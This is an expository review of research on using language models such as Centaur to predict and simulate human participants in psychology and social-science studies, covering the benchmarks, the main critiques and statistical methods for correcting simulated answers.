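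The objection about interventions is strongest against benchmarks made from surveys and records. Experimenters intervene when they set payoffs, change wording and randomly assign people to conditions. A model that predicts held-out experimental conditions has predicted the effects of some interventions, though only of the kinds that experimenters have tried. Centaur was trained and tested on data of this sort, so objections to it have to rest on other grounds.

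### Centaur's training and scores

Binz and colleagues trained and tested Centaur on Psych-101, a dataset they built from the choices of 60,092 people. They picked experiments that had public data on every trial and could be put into words without losing much information, and they transcribed each one by hand. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. It might begin by explaining that the participant must choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, then record that she pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on. Other experiments test memory, the learning of categories, or choices between lotteries. During training, the researchers adjusted the model only for its errors in predicting the participants' choices, not the rest of the text.

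"A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition" compares Centaur with the unmodified Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, including prospect theory and several models of learning from reward. For participants held out of familiar experiments, Centaur predicted better than the specialised model in every experiment but one. The paper also tests Centaur on experiments that Psych-101 did not contain, including the magic-carpet and three-option versions of familiar tasks. To test a completely new domain, it uses questions from a law school admission test, with all studies of logical reasoning kept out of the training data.

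| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better, and they are comparable only within a row. Guessing at random among three options would score 1.10, so the cognitive model in the third row did little better than chance. Binz and colleagues had taken its parameters from the two-option task. Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

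The scores on new participants may understate how well the specialised models predict behaviour. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such a model to each person and test it on that person's other trials. In the comparison with Centaur, each specialised model instead had one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur reads the session so far before it predicts each choice, so it can detect that someone is a slow learner, for example, whereas a learning model with shared parameters assumes that everyone learns at the same speed. Some of Centaur's advantage may therefore come from adapting to the individual, and a comparison in which the specialised models could adapt too would show how much.

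### Which parts of the transcript Centaur uses

A good score doesn't show what information a model used to get it. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted far better than the cognitive models. Centaur might have worked out the task from the remaining text, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made more drastic changes to the four tasks on which it had done best. In one version, they deleted the instructions and kept the record of each trial. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained. In the most extreme version, they kept only the person's sequence of choices.

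Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both when it had no instructions and when it had the misleading one. Given only the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

Their evidence supports part of this conclusion. Centaur did significantly better on every task with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the context. The record of each trial also reveals much of the task. In one of the four tasks, participants decide whether to plant a tree, and the record notes that someone declined and would have earned 50 points by planting it. A person could guess the aim from a few lines like that. The instruction to answer J is also a strange test of prediction, because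 the record that follows it shows a participant who isn't obeying. A model predicting that participant should ignore the instruction, while a simulated participant should follow it, and Binz and colleagues offer Centaur for both purposes.

The result from the version with only choices is harder to explain away, because a model that sees no mention of trees or points can only exploit regularities in the order of the responses. The model's success on two tasks means that the specialised models missed some of those regularities, and that a good score on these tasks is weak evidence that a model captures how people learn about trees. These results don't settle whether the same is true across Psych-101. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) notes that both groups of critics tested only four experiments each. It extends the tests to more experiments and divides a transcript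 into instructions, stimuli, feedback and earlier choices, so that researchers can remove each separately.

### The behaviour Centaur generates by itself

In the tests above, Centaur predicted one choice at a time, and before each prediction it saw what the person had really done up to then. Scientists who want to try out an experiment on simulated people need the model to make all the choices itself, with each one following from its own earlier choices and their outcomes. Researchers call this an open-loop simulation.

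A model can predict a participant's choices accurately and still fail to reproduce her behaviour in simulation. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out more often for 50 trials, and the second pays out more often for the next 50. She stays with the first machine until trial 55, then moves to the second and stays there. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts every choice after her first except the switch, but a simulated participant who follows the rule never switches.

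Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task like this one. It predicted choices trial by trial better than the unmodified Llama. But when each model made its own choices, Centaur adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it kept pressing the same key to the end. Llama's behaviour looked more like normal learning. The comparison data came not from people but from a simple mathematical model of learning from reward, so the result is suggestive but indirect evidence about human behaviour.

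A second test used human data from a task in which people choose between two options either once or six times. People with six choices ahead try the less familiar option more often, because they have time to use what they learn. Psychologists designed the task to measure this effect. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as the specialised model did, but the effect was missing from its own simulations. A third task, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, was not in Centaur's training data. The specialised model predicted and simulated behaviour on this task better than Centaur did, and Centaur made many more errors than people do.

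Binz and colleagues had also simulated the second of these tasks, and reported the opposite. Their simulated participants earned 54.1 points on average and the real ones 52.8, and a statistical test confirmed that the difference was smaller than three points. They also found that the two groups had a similar tendency to seek out information. The average score is a coarse measure, because three points is about the typical difference between two people's scores, and a simulation can match the average without responding to the number of choices left. The reported similarity in information-seeking is harder to reconcile with the results of Namazova and colleagues. To settle which is right, someone would have to rerun both analyses on the same simulated data.

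Others have been more favourable. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who did not work on Centaur, praised it as the first model to do all these kinds of task just as a human subject would. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. Neither addresses the specific failures Namazova and colleagues found, and a model could easily produce convincing data in most tasks but fail in some.

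### Whether Centaur is a theory

Other critics would object to Centaur even if its simulations were perfect. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that its builders did not test it severely on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. The paper also argues that Centaur lacks the basic limits of the human mind, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions make it behave in wildly implausible ways. The deepest objection is that Centaur would teach us little about the mind even if it passed such tests. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) think that Centaur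 leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

Orr and colleagues also note that Binz and colleagues claimed more for Centaur in their preprint than in *Nature*. The preprint called it the first true unified model of human cognition, while the published version treats turning the model into a unified theory as the next step for research. In *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz told BBC Science Focus that he hopes people can later use such models to learn something about the mind. On this point the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Binz and colleagues have been slower to answer the experimental criticisms, and they did not reply to questions from Live Science before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, its report on the doubts about Centaur.

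Binz and colleagues' best answer to the complaint about theory is a case study in the *Nature* paper. In the experiment, people use ratings from four experts to decide which of two products is better. Each rating is positive or negative, and some experts are more reliable than others. The original researchers had considered three strategies: adding up the ratings with more weight on more reliable experts, counting the positive ratings, and following the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently. Binz and colleagues gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and prompted it for an explanation. Its output was that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

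They turned this proposal into a formula, which described people's choices better than any of the three original strategies. It was still far behind Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. So they looked at the ten choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had predicted worst. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it.

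The rule that ratings count first and experts only break ties was evidently too strict, so the researchers replaced it with a weighted average of the two strategies. If only the best expert likes product A and the two least reliable experts like product B, counting ratings favours B by two to one, but following the best expert favours A. Under the new formula, a person who puts more than about 62% of the weight on the best expert will tend to choose A, and anyone else will tend to choose B. The formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read it.

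Psychologists call this method scientific regret minimization. Researchers use the accurate but opaque model to find out which choices are predictable, then look for an idea that accounts for them. Centaur is useful here whether or not it works like a mind. The weakness of the case study is that the researchers designed the last formula after looking at the choices the earlier one had missed, and they seem to have scored it on the same participants. Philosophers would say that the new formula accommodates those choices rather than predicting them, so it still needs a test on new people.

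*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) replaces human participants with Centaur while theories are being developed. Language-model agents ran fifty experiments on it, with 25 simulated participants in each, and proposed theories to explain the results. The researchers then scored the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that theories developed this way can generalize to humans. If that holds more widely, Centaur's simulations are good enough for developing theories, even if they are too unreliable for testing them.

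### Using prediction to find explanations

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used prediction to improve a theory of risky choice. They collected people's choices in nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles, compared with 150 in the 2015 choice prediction competition. They then trained neural networks under different restrictions. The most restricted network had to follow expected utility theory. It could learn any curve for how much people value money, but it had to multiply each value by its probability and add up the results. Another could also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted could use the two gambles in any way.

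With that much data, the less restricted networks predicted held-out choices better than the classical theories did, even when those theories used the best possible curves. The classical theories all assume that people value an outcome in the same way whatever else is on offer, and the data contradicted this. Peterson and colleagues then built a theory that blends two curves for value and two for probability, in proportions that depend on the problem. It predicted choices almost as well as the unrestricted network. Readers can inspect and understand the curves, but a neural network sets the proportions, and that part of the theory is harder to put into words.

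This is a strong reply to the view that prediction and explanation compete, because without a very accurate predictor nobody would have known how much the classical theories missed. But the reply depends on a large dataset, which nobody has for many kinds of behaviour, and on restrictions that came from decades of work on theories of choice.

In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and ten co-authors, including Salganik and Yarkoni, make the general case. They sort research by whether it focuses on particular causes or on predicting outcomes, and by whether it describes the world as it is or as it would be after a change.

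| | Conditions as they are | After an intervention or other change |
|---|---|---|
| Particular causes or features | Descriptive | Explanatory |
| Predicting outcomes | Predictive | Integrative |

The Fragile Families Challenge is a clear example of predictive research. A typical psychology experiment is explanatory, since it tests whether a certain change has an effect, and the researchers may pay little attention to how much of people's behaviour the effect accounts for. Hofman, Watts and their co-authors want more integrative research, in which researchers predict how much outcomes will change under conditions that the data did not include. They can make such predictions with either a causal theory or a language model. Testing these predictions also answers the objection about interventions, because the model in the charity example would fail if incomes changed and wealth did not.

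### What a held-out score can tell us about mechanism

We can often learn about mechanism from a bad score. Expected utility predicted the Zurich gambles hardly better than the baseline, while a lookup table did far better, so people were doing something systematic that the theory leaves out. Some caution is still needed because, as in Shmueli's example, a true theory can predict worse than a false one if researchers have too little data to estimate its parameters.

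A good score is much less informative than a bad one, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises this objection to treating Centaur's success as a sign that it works like the human mind. Shmueli gives an older example. Sailors navigated by Ptolemy's astronomy long after astronomers knew it was wrong, because its predictions of where the stars would appear were accurate enough for ships. For some purposes, accurate prediction is enough. Namazova and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very valuable without modelling how a protein folds. They ask only that a simulator of people behave like people.

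Researchers can also test models on more than choices. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people took to respond, since people generally take longer when they are less certain. These predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. They also predicted the brain activity of 94 people from Centaur's internal states, more accurately than from Llama's. These results make it less likely that Centaur has merely learned which key people press. But a regression can find useful signals among thousands of internal quantities whether or not the model combines them as a brain does. The cognitive model that did much worse in the brain analysis had far fewer internal quantities for the regression to use.

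The most direct way to choose between two mechanisms is to find a situation where they lead to different behaviour. In the study of expert ratings, the strict rule and the weighted average often lead to the same choice of product, and they would score equally on a benchmark made up of such pairs. They can lead to different choices when the best expert prefers one product and a majority prefers the other. To find out which rule people follow, researchers should write down what each rule predicts, then show many pairs of this second kind to new participants.

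## The case for trusting language-model simulation on the evidence so far

Recruiting participants takes time and money, and researchers can't recruit people from the past, such as the voters of 1950. They have therefore asked when a language model's answers could replace people's. One popular view is that once a model has reproduced the human results they have, they may rely on it where they have no human data. Kozlowski and Evans (2025), in *Simulating Subjects*, call this approach validate-then-simulate. For example, some researchers found that a language model reproduced the main effects of experiments with trust games, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who can then send some back. They argued that the model could stand in for people in studies of trust more generally.

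Researchers disagree about how far such a check justifies using a model beyond the setting tested. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, some researchers use the model only for small variations on what they tested, such as a game with more rounds. Binz and colleagues wrote that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Kozlowski and Evans suggest that a match with human data in one setting may be enough to justify simulating people whom researchers can hardly study. But they list six characteristics of current models that are likely to make simulations unrealistic, including uniform answers and the lack of a body, and caution that checks against human data remain essential.

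### Why researchers want simulated people

A simulated sample costs little and can be ready within minutes. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) points out that researchers could run millions of simulated interactions under many experimental conditions, far more than they could run with people. Simulated respondents don't get tired, so a questionnaire can be as long as the researcher likes. Other researchers hope to simulate political elites and small minorities, who are hard to recruit, or to run harsher versions of the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, without hurting anyone. The idea has spread quickly. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht, who is baffled by its appeal, counts several fashionable start-ups and hundreds of research papers.

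Defenders expect simulation to work because of what the models were trained on. To predict the next word in text by very different writers, a model has to learn how those writers talk and what they tend to believe. Kozlowski and Evans think this is how language models come to reproduce the perspectives of many social groups. The training text also includes much writing about people, such as novels, news reports and psychology textbooks.

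This is a good reason to expect some success, but experiments are needed to find out how much. *AI Behavioral Science* notes that researchers simulate hard-to-reach people because data on them is scarce, and that this scarcity also makes it hard to tell whether the simulation is right.

### Simulated survey respondents

Much of this research goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Lisa Argyle and her colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents and had it answer in their place. The words it used to describe political opponents resembled those of the real respondents, and human judges had trouble telling the two apart. The result made simulated samples popular, but GPT-3 is long obsolete and later tests have been more demanding.

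In an influential 2024 criticism, James Bisbee and colleagues found that their simulated respondents came close to the average opinions of real Americans but varied much less, and that the same prompt gave different results when they repeated it over three months. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites five other studies that also found too little variation. Researchers judge the size of a difference between two groups by comparing it with the spread of the answers, so if simulated answers vary too little, a small difference can look large and statistically significant.

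More recent tests show the problem persists. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated samples tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. These errors are particularly bad for pollsters, whose clients usually want to know how opinion divides.

Too little information may be part of the cause, since a persona made from a few demographic facts leaves the model to fill in the rest with whatever is typical. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, therefore gave the model much more. They recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, gender, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on matters such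 as policing, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. The participants and their simulated counterparts then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five experiments. The participants repeated all of these two weeks later.

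The twins matched the answers of the people they represented on 69% of 177 survey questions. People repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves, the figure most often quoted from the study. How impressive this is depends on how well a simple guess would do, which is easier to judge from a later version of the paper that uses Claude Opus 5.5.

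| How the survey answers were predicted | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Persona with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing a person's demographics gave the model only about one point more than always giving the most common answer would have. The interview added nine points. This is good evidence that a model can use what people say about themselves to predict their other opinions. The model rarely just looked up the answer, because the interviews stated it for only about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four more in ten.

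Neither version of the study supports simulating people who have not been interviewed. The twins also failed at economic games, in which participants divided or invested real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error in predicting people's choices was 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information they had. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulations choosing the most profitable option more often than people did. A researcher who validated the twins on opinions and then used them to study generosity would have been misled.

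### Simulated experiments

Simulated people would be most valuable to many social scientists if they could predict the effect of a treatment, such as a message about vaccines, before anybody pays for the experiment. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, 2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The original researchers had registered every experiment in advance, which limits the freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer as a range of Americans would under each condition, and took the difference in average answers between conditions as the predicted effect.

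GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. GPT-4 could have seen some of the results during training, so Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when its training ended, and found its predictions about as accurate. Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that many people would have expected the model to fail on experiments it had not seen. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, and only this one compared the model's predictions for new experiments with human predictions of the same results.

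Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is five times too big. The *Nature* version of the study, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. It also describes a harder test on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments. The correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that treatments in a megastudy usually have the same goal, so the model has to make finer distinctions than when it compares effects from unrelated studies.

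In the later version of Park and colleagues' study, personas with only demographic facts overestimated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 8.2. For twins with interviews and survey answers, the factor was 4.9. The demographic personas' answers to the General Social Survey had 70% of the human spread. If their answers in the experiments were similarly narrow, that would inflate a standardized effect by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so the simulated treatments must also have moved the average answers several times too far.

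Such errors can leave a real study with too few people to reliably detect an effect, because researchers often use the expected effect size to decide how many to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 390 people in each group. If a simulation made that effect look 4.9 times as large, they would recruit fewer than 20 per group.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, also tested language models on 276 field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday life. The models predicted the outcomes correctly 78% of the time, but were less accurate for experiments that involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

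### Effects that people do not show

A simulator should predict real effects and also show no effect where people show none. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) tested both in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* They drew ten articles at random from each of five leading journals in psychology and management, replacing any whose experiments could not be run as text, such as those that depended on participants' own memories, physical measurements or group work. GPT-4 then answered in place of participants in the resulting 154 experiments, with simulated samples one and a half times the size of the originals.

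GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects that had been significant in people, meaning that its result was also significant and in the same direction. It reproduced only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Its effects were on average 1.43 times as large as the originals. Where the original studies had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time. The final version of the paper covered 156 experiments and three models. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and produced significant results for 68% to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

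With so many false alarms, a significant result from a simulation is only weak evidence that an effect is real in people. Suppose an effect has a 50% chance of being real, and a researcher simulates the experiment with GPT-4 and gets a significant result in the direction she expected. If the false alarms in Cui and colleagues' study were equally likely to point either way, the chance that the effect is real rises to 68%. If they all pointed in the expected direction, it rises only to 51%. A human experiment that detects 80% of real effects, and gives false alarms in 5% of cases where there is no effect, would raise it to 97%.

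Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some of these effects may be real and that the original studies missed them. Many psychology studies have been too small to detect weak effects reliably, and the simulated samples were 50% larger than the originals. This probably explains some of the false alarms, but with a rate of 70%, it would be surprising if it explained most of them.

Models also do worse on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender than their average success rate suggests. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on these topics. Cui and colleagues suspect the cause is developers' efforts to stop models from giving offensive answers. People with prejudiced views may therefore be among the hardest to simulate.

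### Simulated societies

Some researchers have the simulated people interact with each other. This work builds on agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simulated people follow simple rules and the researcher watches for patterns such as segregation or political polarization. In the newer simulations a language model decides what each person does, so nobody has to write the rules. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, criticize how weakly researchers have tested such simulations. One common method is to ask human judges whether the simulated people's behaviour seems believable. A model trained on human writing will usually pass because it writes plausible conversations, but the society that results from them can still be unlike any real one.

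A simulated society can be wrong even when each simulated person is nearly accurate, because small errors can build up as agents respond to one another. Suppose each real person who hears a rumour passes it on to 0.9 new people on average, and each simulated person to 1.1. The difference would be hard to spot in any one agent, but the rumour would die out among real people and might spread to most of the simulated ones. To validate such a simulation, researchers would have to compare the whole simulated society with a real one, and they often have only one case to compare it with.

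### From known results to new ones

All these studies compare simulated people with real ones in cases where researchers already had the human data. A researcher who follows validate-then-simulate infers from a match in those cases that the model will also match people in cases where there are no data to check. This inference depends on several assumptions.

The known results must not be in the model's training data, or its success may be partly due to memorization. Aher and colleagues (2023) asked for this in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, but acknowledged that it is hard to enforce when other people have trained the model.

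The new case must also be of the same kind as the tested ones, which isn't always easy to judge. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded test items in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The answers of the language models, including Centaur, then differed markedly from people's. They conclude that researchers must validate a model against people for every new application, which would rule out validate-then-simulate altogether. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, makes the same objection more generally. A model may do well at filling in missing survey answers, but it is hard to see how it could accurately simulate responses under conditions that nobody has observed.

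This objection is too strong if the new case comes from a well-defined set. The economists Benjamin Manning and John Horton showed how to handle such cases in *General Social Agents*. A researcher lists every version of a game that she cares about, such as those with different numbers of players or different stakes, and collects human data for a random sample of them. She uses part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. Because she drew the games at random, her estimate of accuracy holds for the whole list, and she can calculate its margin of error, but she can't assume it holds for other games.

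A test is good evidence for an application only if both use the same model, prompt and quantity of interest. Bisbee and colleagues found that answers to one prompt changed within months, and Park and colleagues report that simulations from demographic facts varied much less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with the older GPT-4o. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. The *Nature* study shows that a model can rank treatments correctly without giving usable estimates of the size of their effects.

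Even a model that meets all these conditions can mislead if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose supporters of two parties both give an average of 20 dollars to a charity, and a model predicts 22 dollars for one party and 18 for the other. Its average error is zero and neither prediction is far off, but a researcher would report a false gap of 4 dollars. The exaggerated differences in the Pew report are errors of this type. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis based on its labels was biased by about 30%. The analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

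Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show formally that high accuracy does not rule out this problem. If a researcher replaces human answers with simulated ones, the errors must not change the averages her estimate depends on. Checking this requires human answers to the same questions, which would leave little need for the simulation. Unlike the other conditions, which can in principle be checked in advance, this one can't, and it is the main reason a record of past matches cannot guarantee the next result.

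### How defenders reply

Defenders of simulation mostly accept that these errors exist and argue that researchers can reduce them. Anthis and colleagues name five obstacles, all of which they consider tractable: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), "alienness" (reaching humanlike answers in very unhuman ways) and poor generalization. Some remedies are simple. Nicole Meister and her colleagues at Stanford got a more realistic spread of answers when they asked a model to simulate thirty people at once, and did better still when they also showed it how the group had answered a related question. The related answers helped with opinions, which tend to be correlated, but less with tastes, since someone who likes war novels may or may not like mysteries.

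Fine-tuning helps as well. Kolluri and colleagues report that it brought their strongest model's predictions for new studies 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. Park and colleagues compared simulations with people on eight kinds of distortion, such as compressed variation and inflated effects. Giving a model people's interviews and survey answers removed a median of 53.5% of the distortion found when the model had only demographic facts, and fine-tuning a smaller model on the same material removed 69%. Neither method reduced the distortion in the economic games. Players simulated from the interviews and survey answers were still too focused on earnings, while the fine-tuned ones contributed more than people did.

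These results weaken the claim that language models are inherently unable to simulate people. But the most effective remedies all used more human data, often from the same people or on closely related questions. Better models seem to have helped less. In Park and colleagues' study, twins given interviews answered 68.9% of the survey questions correctly with GPT-4o and 69.4% with the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5, although the scoring may have changed slightly between the two versions of the paper. If this is typical, progress in simulating individuals will depend on collecting more data from people, which is the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

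The defenders' better argument is that a researcher with no human data would otherwise have to rely on somebody's judgement, which may be poor. In the studies by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted treatment effects about as well as the pooled forecasts of many people, at very little cost. Manning and Horton, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025), make a similar case against existing theories, which researchers can rarely apply to a new setting without ad hoc changes. They argue that simulated agents need few or no such changes.

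This argument justifies using simulations as forecasts, which Recht distinguishes from measurements. A forecaster may predict an election by any method that works, even without talking to voters, because the votes will eventually show whether she was right. A poll is supposed to measure what people think now, and no later event will correct a simulated one. Forecasts of experiments are similarly safe if somebody will run the experiment.

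Hewitt told Miller that before testing a message on climate change or vaccines he would certainly simulate the experiment and use the results to supplement his intuition. But he did not think researchers could yet be confident, for most uses, that their case was close enough to those on which a model had been validated. A bad simulation does little harm when researchers use it only to choose which of ten messages to test on real people, because the experiment will expose the mistake.

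## The case for collecting human data in every study

A bad simulation does little harm if a study with real people will follow it. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Jessica Hullman, David Broska, Huaman Sun and Aaron Shaw accept simulated answers as a way of deciding what to study. But they think a researcher making a claim about people needs people's answers to the question the claim concerns, however well the model did on earlier questions.

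A researcher who collects human data can still use simulated answers. If she asks a small number of people, she can use their answers to correct a much larger simulated sample, and the two together can give a more precise estimate than the human answers alone. The method is sound, but so far the gain has usually been small.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Research is confirmatory when a researcher tests a particular hypothesis implied by a theory. It is exploratory when the theory allows many possible effects and the researcher looks for the ones that exist. Hullman and her co-authors imagine a researcher who suspects that mindfulness exercises make students study more by improving their self-control. She could choose among many exercises and many ways of measuring how much students study, and probably only a few combinations would show an effect.

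A language model can help her choose which designs to test. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible designs would work. At the rates Cui and colleagues measured, GPT-4 would produce a significant effect in the expected direction for about 8 of those 10. If its false positives are equally likely to go in either direction, it would also produce such an effect for about 32 of the 90 that don't work. She could then test 40 designs on students instead of 100, but she would miss two that work. If she instead reported the 40 simulated effects as findings, about four in five would be false.

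Hullman and her co-authors are cautious even about this use, because social scientists often look for small effects, which a slight bias in the model can hide or reverse. They cite a project in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones.

### Why a good record is not enough

Economists accept an estimate from a randomized experiment because the experimenter controls random assignment, which rules out most rival explanations. A researcher who replaces people with a model has no such guarantee. Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan prove in *Large Language Models* that a model can safely replace human measurement in every study anyone might run only if it reproduces that measurement exactly in every case.

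A single study can tolerate some error in simulated answers. If no simulated answer were more than 2 points out on a 100-point scale, the average would be at most 2 points out, and a difference between two groups would be at most 4 points out. But many survey experiments look for effects smaller than that. Benchmarks also usually report a model's average error rather than its largest, and they report it for questions other than the researcher's, so they can't rule out errors that differ between the groups being compared.

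Ludwig and colleagues show how much a result can depend on choices that seem harmless. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each model, and then related the labels to the company's later share price. The size and sometimes the direction of the estimated relationship changed with the model and the prompt. A researcher who simulates survey respondents must also choose a model and a prompt. Without human answers, she can't tell which version to believe, and if she hopes for a particular result, she can keep changing the prompt until she gets it.

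### Correcting a simulated average

Statistical calibration means correcting simulated answers with a sample of real human answers to the same questions. One widely used version is prediction-powered inference. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults support a policy. She has descriptions of 10,000 adults drawn at random from the population, perhaps from census records, and uses a language model to simulate each person's answer. She also asks 200 other adults, drawn at random from the same population, and uses the model to simulate their answers too.

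The model's answers for the 10,000 average 0.62, which means that 62% of the simulated adults support the policy. Among the 200 people she asked, the real answers average 0.50 and the model's answers average 0.58, so the model was 0.08 too high for the people she could check. She therefore takes 0.08 off the simulated average and estimates support at 0.54. In symbols, with Y for a person's answer, f for the model's prediction, N for the number of simulated cases and n for the number of people asked:

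estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

The first sum runs over the simulated cases and the second over the people asked. In any population, the average answer equals the average prediction plus the average gap between answer and prediction. The estimate takes both averages from random samples, so it is right on average however bad the model is. If the model had predicted support from everybody, its average prediction would be 1.00 in both samples, and the estimate would be 1.00 + (0.50 − 1.00) = 0.50, the share of the 200 people who expressed support.

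The researcher can rearrange the same sum as 0.50 + (0.62 − 0.58), which starts from the human average and corrects it for chance differences between her sample and the population. Judging by their descriptions, the 200 people she sampled were a little less likely than the population to support the policy, so she raises her estimate. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that this is an old formula, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

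### When the simulated answers help

Being right on average does not make 0.54 a better estimate than 0.50 in this particular study. To compare them, the researcher needs to know how much each would vary if she repeated the study with new samples:

variance with the people alone = Var(Y) / n

variance with the correction = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

With 10,000 simulated cases the term Var(f) / N is almost zero, so the correction helps if the gaps between people and model vary less than people's answers do. For that, the model has to be good at predicting who will say yes and who will say no. A constant bias does no harm, because if the model always overestimated by exactly 0.08, every gap would be the same and a handful of people would be enough to remove the error.

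Suppose the model matched the real answers of 120 of the 200 people. Half of the people said yes, so their answers have a variance of 0.25. The gap is zero for the 120 people the model got right and plus or minus one for the other 80, and its variance is 0.39. The corrected estimate therefore has a standard error of 0.045, compared with 0.035 for the plain human average. Even with 10,000 simulated answers, the corrected estimate is only about as precise as a plain average of 125 people's answers.

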